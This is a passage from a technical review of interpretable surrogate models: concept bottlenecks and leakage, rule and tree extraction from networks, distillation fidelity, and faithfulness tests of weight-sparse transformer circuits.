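The residual path can also make corrections less effective. In one experiment, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures didn't. A simple fix is to delete the weight of "dog" for the class "table" and rescale the other weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual path but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with it, presumably because the residual path could still respond to the deleted concept. But when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete in similar cases, the gains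 were almost equal, at 9.9 points without the residual path and 9.4 with it. The volunteers needed about half a minute per model and no new data.

### Splitting the images among several experts

*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the images among several interpretable experts, whereas a single linear layer applies the same weights to every image. The procedure is called "route, interpret, repeat". A selector uses an image's concept scores to determine whether the first expert should handle it. The expert learns to reproduce the network's outputs on its share of the images with logical rules about concepts. The procedure then subtracts the expert's outputs from the network's and retrains the network's last layers to predict the difference on the remaining images. This retrained network is the black box for the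 next round. The rounds stop once the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%.

Different experts can use different evidence for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules include a solid belly pattern, another's include a multicoloured back, and a third's include grey legs.

In a test with a vision transformer and 200 bird species, the first expert and the remaining network were together about 92% accurate after the first round, with most of the correct answers coming from the network. In later rounds the experts took over more of the images, and the network became less accurate on those that remained. After six experts, 95% of the images had readable rules, and the experts were 91% accurate on them. The original network also did badly on the remaining images, so they seem to be inherently hard to classify.

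| Images and network | Original network | Experts only (share covered) | Experts and remaining network | One set of rules for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet101 | 88% | 86% (90%) | 84% | 80% |
| Birds, transformer | 92% | 91% (95%) | 90% | 89% |
| Animals, ResNet101 | 89% | 87% (91%) | 86% | 85% |
| Animals, transformer | 99% | 97% (94%) | 94% | 96% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts match the original network, but they compare the experts on the easier images with the network on all images. On all images, the full system loses two to five points. In the last row, it also does worse than a single set of rules. People can read each expert's rules, but the selectors are neural networks, so readers can't see why an image went to one expert rather than another.

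The rules exposed one network's reliance on image backgrounds. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to separate waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where the background usually matched the bird. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land, and the rule for one misclassified waterbird included "forest". Editing that rule would not have changed the network's features, so they retrained the network with a technique that removes background information, then extracted new experts. These recognised 89% to 91% of waterbirds on either background, and their rules no longer included backgrounds.

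### Passing on prototypes

A prototype network compares patches of a new image with stored patches from training images. When it classifies a bird, for example, it can support the classification by showing which part of the bird resembles which stored patch. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the design, which identified car models with accuracy within three percentage points of ordinary networks.

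*Proto2Proto* (Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) transfers prototypes from a large teacher network to a smaller student. One loss pulls each of the student's prototypes towards the corresponding prototype in the teacher. Another makes the student's features match the teacher's, but only at patches that closely resemble a prototype. The student also reuses the teacher's decision layer unchanged.

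On bird species, the student was 75.5% accurate when trained alone and 79.8% with the transfer, slightly above its teacher's 79.2%. A score for how closely the student's and teacher's prototypes pick out the same patches, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.18 to 0.74. Training rewards similar prototypes, so a high score is partly expected, and the comparison with ordinary distillation is more informative. On cars, an established distillation method produced a student with 83.3% accuracy but a prototype score of only 0.27, while Proto2Proto reached 84.0% and 0.72. A student can therefore gain most of the accuracy without relying on the same parts of the image as its teacher.

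Because the teacher must already be a prototype network, the method can't make a black box interpretable, though it can make an interpretable model smaller. The teacher and student must also have the same number of prototypes.

### Sending a correction back

Recent methods often find concepts in the features first and name them afterwards, which avoids specifying concepts that the network never learned. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) breaks each image's CLIP features into a few active directions and names each direction with the closest word from a large vocabulary. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to name and score the concepts, then rebuilds each image's features from a selected set of them and trains a linear layer on the result.

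Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, use a concept model to repair the network it came from. They find classes that the network often confuses, such as two kinds of flower, and fit a linear concept layer to the network's outputs for those classes. They then set to zero the weights of concepts that push the layer away from the right class or towards a wrong one. Finally, they distil the edited layer back into the network.

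The training targets change the probabilities of only the confused classes. Suppose the network gives bougainvillea 0.5, sword lily 0.3 and all other flowers a total of 0.2, while the edited concept layer splits the probability between the first two 25% to 75%. The targets are then 0.2 for bougainvillea and 0.6 for sword lily, and the other flowers stay at 0.2. In one such case, the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", and the network then correctly identified a sword lily that it had previously classified as a bougainvillea.

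The largest gain was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10. Xiong and colleagues also tried removing random concepts, on three datasets with two networks each. Removing the concepts they had identified as harmful raised accuracy by 0.72 points on average, but removing random ones still raised it by 0.30 points. Some of the benefit must come from something other than the choice of concepts, possibly the extra training on validation images, which the original network didn't get. Distilling an unedited concept layer back into the network would have measured this effect.

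### Whether the named concepts decide

One objection to all these concept models is that a score can carry more information than the concept it is named after. Suppose a model has to recognise four equally common animals from one concept, "stripes", and gives zebras a score of 0.9, tigers 0.7, horses 0.2 and lions 0.1. A classifier that uses the exact scores can identify every animal correctly, even though stripes are the only concept in its explanation. If it were given only whether each animal has stripes, it could be right at most half the time.

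Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy above what the true concepts allow, which is 50 points in this example. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a measure from information theory for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(score, class) − I(true concept, class)] / H(class))

H is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much of it the score or the true concept removes. With four equally common animals, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing whether the animal really has stripes removes 1 bit, and knowing the exact score removes both bits, so the leakage is 0.5.

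With enough concept scores, a model can match the original network's accuracy even if the concept names are meaningless, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are real. For example, a network might have two features, a and b, and someone could label two arbitrary sums, 2a + b and a − b, "stripes" and "beak". Adding the sums gives 3a, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives 3b, so a linear layer can recover both features and do whatever the original last layer did. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, for features that vary in only a limited number of directions. On CIFAR-100, they found that models with named concepts did little or no better than models with the same number of random directions.

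They also tested the concepts directly, using artificial images of single shapes with known colours and textures. For the last column of the table, they replaced the trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. This rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
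|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, even where the correct rule does barely better than guessing (about 3%). Random label errors do little harm because they cancel out in training, but a model trained on consistent errors, such as every stretch of water being labelled "boat", learns the wrong concept. CLIP and the detector were trained mainly on natural images, so they may do better on real photographs than on these shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat wrong concepts as a separate problem from leakage, since a model can have either without the other.

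*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the class, so any accuracy well above chance must come from something else. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage, while the label-free design leaked strongly because its last layer used class information contained in the exact scores.

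Another design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept internally as a list of numbers. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that a linear classifier using these lists was more accurate than one using the visible scores, by 5.3 points in one test and 16.3 points in another.

The simplest fix is to round each score to yes or no, as in the hard concept bottleneck models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). In the example, zebras and tigers would then have identical scores, and the model would need another concept, such as "mane", to separate them. Rounding limits how much extra information each score can carry, but it doesn't correct a score that tracks the wrong thing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence each other and each decision, and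 reports less leakage as a result. Such limits can reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models with a side path around the concepts can lose much of their accuracy when that path is closed.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a repair has worked. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists energy-based models, which score how well an image, its concepts and its class fit together, among the designs that reduce leakage. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had the lowest leakage score of four designs, 0.002 compared with 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, because it predicted the class from the image and not from its concepts.

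Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two checks on the concepts. The first needs no concept labels for the task. It trains a classifier to distinguish the pictures used to learn the concepts from the pictures in the task. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less the concepts can be trusted, and in their experiments this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. The second check measures how strongly the errors in automatic labels correlate with the network's features, since only such errors distort what the model learns. Grounding DINO scored slightly better than CLIP on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.142 compared with 0.152, but its concepts gave 4% accuracy with the correct rule, while CLIP's gave 54%. The second check also requires true concept labels for at least a sample of images, and these methods were designed to work without such labels.

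## How closely the student matches its teacher

A student that explains a network should copy even the network's mistakes, so some researchers report agreement with the teacher, rather than accuracy, as their main result.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

KBANN's rule extraction needed access to a network's weights. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which uses only the network's outputs and so works on any black box.

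An ordinary decision tree chooses its lower splits using few training examples, so TREPAN generates more. Before choosing a split, it collects the training examples that reach that point in the tree. If there are fewer than 1,000, it adds random inputs that meet every condition on the path, and the network labels them all.

As with Lu and Lee's uniform sampling, some of the random inputs are unrealistic, because TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, using that feature's distribution in the training data. One test task was to identify the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, and drawing each vote independently must produce many imaginary members who vote with both parties about equally.

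TREPAN decides where to grow the tree next by giving each node a priority:

priority = share of inputs that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. Each split has the form "at least M of these N conditions", like the rules extracted from KBANN. The algorithm starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as they improve the split. It ends a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same class to every input that reaches it, and in the experiments it stopped growing the tree at 15 splits.

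The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard learner that used only the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's mistakes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
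| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

Craven and Shavlik did not report the last column, but for tasks with two classes it can be calculated from the others. (For heart disease, this assumes the task was to tell disease from no disease.) On promoters, the tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of sequences, and the tree is 3.0 points less accurate. The network must therefore be right on 8.65% of all sequences where they disagree, and the tree on 5.65%. Since the network is wrong on 9.4% of sequences, the tree repeats the network's mistake on the remaining 3.75%, which is 40% of the network's mistakes. So the tree agrees with the network on 85.7% of sequences overall but reproduces less than half of its errors.

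Fidelity scores also need a baseline, because any two competent models agree on most cases. Craven and Shavlik did not measure how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, but their accuracies put an upper limit on it. On heart disease the accuracies differed by 13.5 points, so the trees and networks could have agreed on at most 86.5% of cases, and TREPAN clearly did better. On the other three tasks the limits are 93.8%, 96.2% and 97.0%, all higher than TREPAN's fidelity, so the C4.5 trees, which never used the network, might have matched it as closely as TREPAN did.

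TREPAN's trees averaged 9 to 12 splits, while C4.5's had 155 on protein-coding DNA. But split counts make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because each split can list several conditions. On promoters, its trees contained about 24 conditions, compared with 11 for C4.5.

### Evolving rules to match a network

Kodavanti's NeuroRule searches for rule sets instead of trees. It starts with 100 rule sets and recombines and alters them over 200 generations, favouring those that most often give the network's answer. When several rules apply to a patient, each adds its weight to the total for its class, and the rule set predicts the class with the highest total. In some runs, the search also aimed to use as few conditions as possible.

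Using three medical datasets, Kodavanti trained each network only on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the range, then tested it on other patients from the middle and on patients with extreme values. The table gives accuracy for both groups when the middle group covered 90% of the data.

| Dataset | Network | Rules, matching only | Conditions | Rules, matching and brevity | Conditions |
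|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9%, 88.7% | 93.8%, 93.8% | 73 | 96.1%, 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0%, 74.4% | 87.6%, 84.4% | 75 | 86.8%, 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6%, 69.7% | 71.2%, 70.6% | 101 | 71.6%, 70.7% | 13.9 |

Adding a goal of brevity made the rule sets far smaller and barely reduced their accuracy, but it also removed the advantage of having a teacher. Kodavanti evolved other rule sets directly on the true labels, with the middle group covering 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The rules that copied the network were more accurate than these in 15 of 18 comparisons without the brevity goal, but in only eight with it. A likely explanation is that the teacher and the brevity goal both keep the rules from fitting noise, so adding one helps little when the other is already in use.

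Kodavanti reports the rules' accuracy on the test patients but not their fidelity, although the search maximises agreement with the network. When the middle group covered 80% of the breast cancer data, the network classified all the middle test patients correctly, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity. On the extreme patients, the network was 75.9% accurate and the rules found without the brevity goal were 90.9% accurate, so the two agreed on at most 85% of these patients. The higher accuracy helps if the rules will replace the network, but it makes them a worse description of it. On the diabetes data, both models were about 72% accurate on middle patients, so the fidelity could be anywhere from about 45% to 99%.

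The short rule sets for breast cancer also reached 94.7% fidelity on the middle patients, with an average of 1.5 conditions. One or two conditions can hardly describe how a network with two hidden layers combines a patient's measurements, but they predict its answer in about 19 of 20 cases because most of those cases are easy.

### Students that could match but don't

A small tree may disagree with its teacher simply because it is too small to copy it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, ruled out this explanation by giving each student network the same architecture as its teacher, so a student with its teacher's weights would be a perfect copy. They trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities, so the true labels couldn't cause them to disagree with the teacher.

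In an experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher was a small network trained on only 200 images. After training on enough other images labeled by the teacher, a student agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. Agreement stayed below 80% with a deeper network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, even after Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the training set.

The first of two possible causes is that the training images might not determine the teacher's behaviour fully enough, so a student could match the teacher on all of them and still differ elsewhere. To test this, the researchers altered the images in many ways and also tried images the teacher had never seen. With a teacher made of five networks, the best alteration gave 86% agreement, but ordinary images with the temperature raised to 4 gave 84.5%. Unseen images gave about 85% at best.

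The evidence was much stronger for the other possible cause, that training failed to find the copy. Students often disagreed with their teachers on the images they had trained on. With a combination of heavy alterations, agreement on the training images fell to about 60%. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway towards the answer:

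starting weights = λ × teacher's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

Training settled on a different and worse solution when λ was 0.25 or below, but the student reached nearly 100% agreement with its teacher when λ was 0.375. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. A perfect solution was known to exist, and the student found it only when it started nearby, so the failure must lie in the optimisation.

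The most literal warm start reuses the teacher's weights, but most interpretable students can't do this. A decision tree, for example, has no weights in common with a network. A greedy tree-learning algorithm can also miss a small tree that matches the teacher exactly.

Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that studies of readable students usually lack. They trained some students to copy a different, independently trained teacher, then measured those students' agreement with the original teacher. This agreement was often nearly as high as that of the original teacher's own students. Much of the apparent copying therefore came from student and teacher classifying the same images correctly.

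Later work has mostly confirmed that students rarely match their teachers fully, but has found that distillation's effect on agreement depends on the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave students the same architecture as their teachers and compared them with independently trained networks. On small photographs in 200 classes, distillation had hardly any effect when the teacher fitted its training images almost perfectly. The student disagreed with this teacher on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for an independent network. Such a teacher's soft labels contain little beyond the correct answers. When the teacher was trained on randomly altered images, which it couldn't fit so closely, distillation lowered disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6% and raised agreement on the teacher's mistakes by about 12 percentage points.

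Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students never agreed perfectly with their teachers, even when the students had much less data. But the students that gained the most agreement also gained the most accuracy. Stanton and colleagues had found that closer copies could be less accurate when teacher and student had the same architecture and training data. In that setting, the student has less to gain from copying.

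*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports clearer success in particle physics, where networks classify the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models and reduced the KL divergence between them by more than half on average. Capacity still mattered at the smallest sizes, where one student with about a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

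### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

High agreement on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee agreement on new kinds of input, where a reader most needs an explanation to predict what the network will do. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by simplifying part of each of several small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and comparing the simplified networks with the originals. People use such simplified networks as stand-ins that are easier to understand, just as they use distilled students, although the two are not the same.

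The first task was to close brackets. In the sequence "( [ ] )", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. One group of test sequences repeated nesting patterns from training with different brackets, a second had new patterns, and a third had deeper nesting. The original networks were almost perfect on the first two groups and about 75% accurate on the third.

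A transformer finds the right bracket through attention. Each position in the sequence computes a list of numbers called a query, which is compared with a list called a key at each position it can look back to. The better a key matches the query, the more the network uses information from that key's position. In these networks, the first layer computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second searched for the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

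Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. One kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most, and another replaced each query and key with the nearest of a limited set of typical ones. Both depend on a sample of training data. The third, which needs no data, made each position use only its best match instead of a blend.

With only four directions kept, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on almost 100% of sequences with familiar patterns. On new patterns, its answers differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all right. A version with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12, which the original could often handle. The strongest directions probably carry coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but not the finer distinctions the network needs for unfamiliar sequences. Someone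 who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how well the original handles new patterns.

The third simplification, by contrast, made the original network look more capable than it was. It matched the network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a reader relying on it would expect the network to succeed in some cases where it fails. Agreement on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore did not guarantee agreement on another.

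In the second task, larger networks trained on Java code predicted the next character. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention component at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java, but it did not clearly drop on deeply nested Java code. The largest drop came when they simplified a component that copies words from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

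All these networks were small, and fitting the simplifications to more varied data might narrow the gaps. But the results are consistent with those from actual students, such as NeuroRule's breast cancer rules and Eshbaugh's linear model of house prices, which matched its network much less well in the poorest areas.

### Whether the student uses the same evidence

Two models can also agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input. Researchers often study this in image networks with heat maps, which mark the regions that most influenced a prediction. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) asked whether distillation preserves what these maps show. They distilled a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one, using five combinations of the temperature T and the teacher's weight α.

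A coarse and a detailed heat map were made for each image and compared with a hand-drawn outline of the object. One score was the share of the map's total heat that fell inside the outline, and the other was the share of its hottest pixels that did.

The teacher's weight, α, had the largest effect. With α at 0.1, the student's accuracy rose slightly, to 74.0%, and the heat inside the outline on the coarse maps rose by 4% relative to a student without distillation. With α at 0.9, accuracy fell and all four scores got worse, by up to 27%. Raising the temperature from 4 to 10 changed little. On the detailed maps, the heat inside the outline fell by about 8% or more in every setting. Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation transfers the broad location of a network's heat more easily than its fine structure. But the other score on the detailed maps, for the hottest pixels, rose by about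 5% in two of the five settings.

A small vision transformer improved on all four scores when larger networks were distilled into it, and its accuracy rose from 74.6% to about 80.8%. The students had already been trained before distillation began, so the additional training may account for some of the changes.

These scores can't show whether the student uses the same evidence as the teacher, because they compare the student's maps with the object rather than with the teacher's maps. If a teacher recognised boats by the water around them, a student that copied it perfectly would score worse than one that used the boat itself. Proto2Proto comes closer by measuring whether the two networks' prototypes pick out the same patches.

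Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, trained students to copy the teacher's choice of evidence directly. Teacher and student each have a selector and a predictor. The selector picks a small share of the input, such as 15% of an image's patches or 10% of a review's words, and the predictor classifies the input from that selection alone, so a reader can see exactly which parts the predictor received.

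Such models are hard to train from labels, because the selector learns what is useful from the predictor, which receives only what the selector passes on. Dai and Goebel add two terms to the student's ordinary loss: the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities of selecting each patch or word, and the usual distillation loss on predictions. A shared temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the teacher's choices start out soft and become nearly binary.

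| Task | Student | Selected evidence, no teacher | Selected evidence, with teacher | Whole input, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 88.9% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny | 79.7% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Small | 77.9% | 84.5% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Tiny | 64.5% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
| Film reviews | Small | 88.1% | 90.6% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews | Mini | 86.3% | 89.2% | 87.7% |

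Most of the student's gain came from copying which patches the teacher selected. On CIFAR-10, the small student reached 96.7% accuracy when it copied only the teacher's selections, but 70.2% when it copied only the predictions, which was worse than having no teacher. The teacher bases its predictions on patches that the student may not have selected, so copying only the predictions probably trains the predictor on targets that its own patches don't support. Accuracy was 91.1% when the teacher was another small model instead of a stronger one, so the gain depended mainly on how good the teacher was.

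On film reviews, distilled models that used a tenth of the words outperformed models that used all the words. This comparison favours the distilled models because the others were trained without a teacher.

Dai and Goebel measured accuracy but not how often the student and teacher selected the same patches or words. The selections are also less transparent than they look, because the selector is a black box that processes the whole input. It could, for instance, learn to select a corner patch for every image of a cat, and the predictor could learn that code. The patch would determine the answer without being evidence for it. Dai and Goebel acknowledge this risk and argue that copying a validated teacher limits the student's ability to develop such codes.

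### Rudin's objection and the replies

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, partly because an explanation that sometimes differs from the model is sometimes wrong. An explanation that never differs could replace the model, since it can do the same job.

A student that replaces its teacher can differ from it as long as the student is accurate, and the teacher is supposed to become unnecessary. The teacher may still have been needed to find the student. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on three. They also beat trees that used the same "at least M of N" splits but were learned without the network. NeuroRule is weaker evidence that the teacher is needed, since its advantage disappeared when the rules had to be brief.

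A student that copies its network imperfectly is a real problem when it is meant to explain a network still in use. One response is to give an explanation only where the copy is good. In *YASENN*, Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018) copy a network with a series of trees, one for each layer, and use the trees to divide the inputs into groups that people can describe. They suggest setting a limit on the copying error and giving no explanation for cases that exceed it or fall into very small groups. They argue that in practice, explaining most decisions extremely well can matter more than explaining all of them moderately well.

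Both models are available when a decision is made, so it is easy to check whether they agree and to give the student's explanation only when they do. But this leaves out many of the cases an auditor cares about. On promoters, TREPAN's tree disagrees with the network on 14.3% of sequences, which would get no explanation. The network is wrong on about 40% of those sequences and on only 4% of the rest. Disagreement is a useful warning that the network may be wrong, but most of the network's mistakes would go unexplained.

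The second half of the dilemma applies only if an explanation covers every input. Zharov and colleagues also propose refitting the trees to a narrower set of cases, such as young customers with low incomes. Even if an explanation always matched the network within that group, the bank would still need the network for everyone else. This reply holds for explaining particular decisions, but not for a student meant to describe the whole network.

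Even a perfect copy would be useful for examining past decisions. If a rule set matched a lender's network on all of last year's applications, an auditor could use it to look for unfair patterns in the refusals, whether or not the lender kept using the network.

A student can give the same answers as the network for different reasons. Suppose that in a bank's records, the people with high incomes are the same people who have large savings. A tree that tests income could then agree on every record with a network that uses only savings, so comparing their answers on those records would not reveal the difference. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as changing only the savings figure and checking whether the network's answer changes.

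## Tests inside language models paired with a sparser copy

A copy can agree with a network on every possible input and still compute its answers differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small two-step network with four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer returns "yes" if both pairs differ. The researchers trained a copy that was right on all 16 possible inputs but had no second step, and instead went straight from the inputs to the final answer, like a lookup table.

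An intervention can reveal the difference between the models. Suppose both pairs differ, so both models return "yes". If an experimenter erases the first layer's signal that a differs from b, the original switches to "no" because its second layer depends on that signal. The copy should still return "yes" because it never uses it.

Nobody knows in advance what steps a language model follows, and a sparser copy may store the same information in a different place or form. An experimenter changes the value of a unit in the copy whose role people understand, then translates that change into the original's internal state. If the original's output changes as the copy predicts, that is some evidence that the original uses the same information.

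### Training with most weights at zero

The copy has to be readable for this to work. Units in an ordinary dense transformer are hard to read because each takes part in many unrelated computations and each concept is spread over many units. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI discouraged this by giving each unit very few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end.

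They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens (words or pieces of code), such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

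The circuit for closing quotes has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which quote mark the model predicts.

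Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. One open bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. Two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation of the sparse model but weaker evidence about the dense ones, which could fail on long lists for some other reason.

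Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Whether the small circuits are real

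Freezing units at their average values is a lenient test of a circuit. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires that replacing any unit outside the circuit with its value from a randomly chosen other text doesn't hurt performance, and that any two values the explanation treats as equivalent are interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. In early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to satisfy than the average-value test. Some units also carry information in how active they are, which is missing from a description of when they switch on.

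Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits, and the difference was clear on two of three tasks. But the search also found circuits for a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 units was more than 95% accurate on this task, compared with about ten units for the real task of predicting "she" or "he". Finding a small circuit that performs a task therefore does not prove that the model contains a mechanism for it.

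Drori also found circuits that worked for the wrong reason. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the sentences used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right about 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied largely on the first name. But many of the 77 circuits that performed well enough in the search were almost always wrong on those sentences. Like the simplified networks that Friedman and colleagues tested, these circuits misrepresented how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

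Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. The search in these experiments set removed units to zero, and Drori thinks freezing them at their averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found the places in a large text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions describing those places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the best description was just the words "import" and "from".

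To score a description, they restored the weight only in the places it covers, then only in all the other places:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns when a removed weight is restored only in the described places, and inverse is the share that returns when it is restored everywhere else. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it in the described places lowers the loss by 0.00036, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 0.00004, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A description had to score at least 0.75 and cover no more than half of the text. The strictest test required a reliably high average score on ten new samples of text.

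| Model | Nonzero weights described, same text | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%, but more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable description.

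Some of those weights may have a clear role that the method can't express, because the functions look only at nearby tokens. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does there.

### Carrying a change across a bridge

People mostly use dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model through a sparse one. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They placed a bridge of two learned maps before each part. The encoder f converts the dense model's state into the sparse model's, and the decoder g converts it back. The decoder is linear, so it treats a concept as a direction in the dense model's state, much as Boix-Adserà's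 probes do.

Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the states of the dense and sparse models at point i, and y the dense model's final output. Sᵢ and Dᵢ stand for everything that the sparse and dense models compute from that point on. Training adds three losses to the sparse model's ordinary loss for predicting text:

translation = Σ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

dense to sparse = Σ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

sparse to dense = Σ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

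NMSE is a normalised mean squared error, and each sum runs over all the bridges. The first loss penalises translation errors in both directions. For the second, the dense model starts the computation, a bridge translates its state, and the sparse model finishes. The third reverses the roles. The second and third losses both penalise differences between the final output and the dense model's own prediction.

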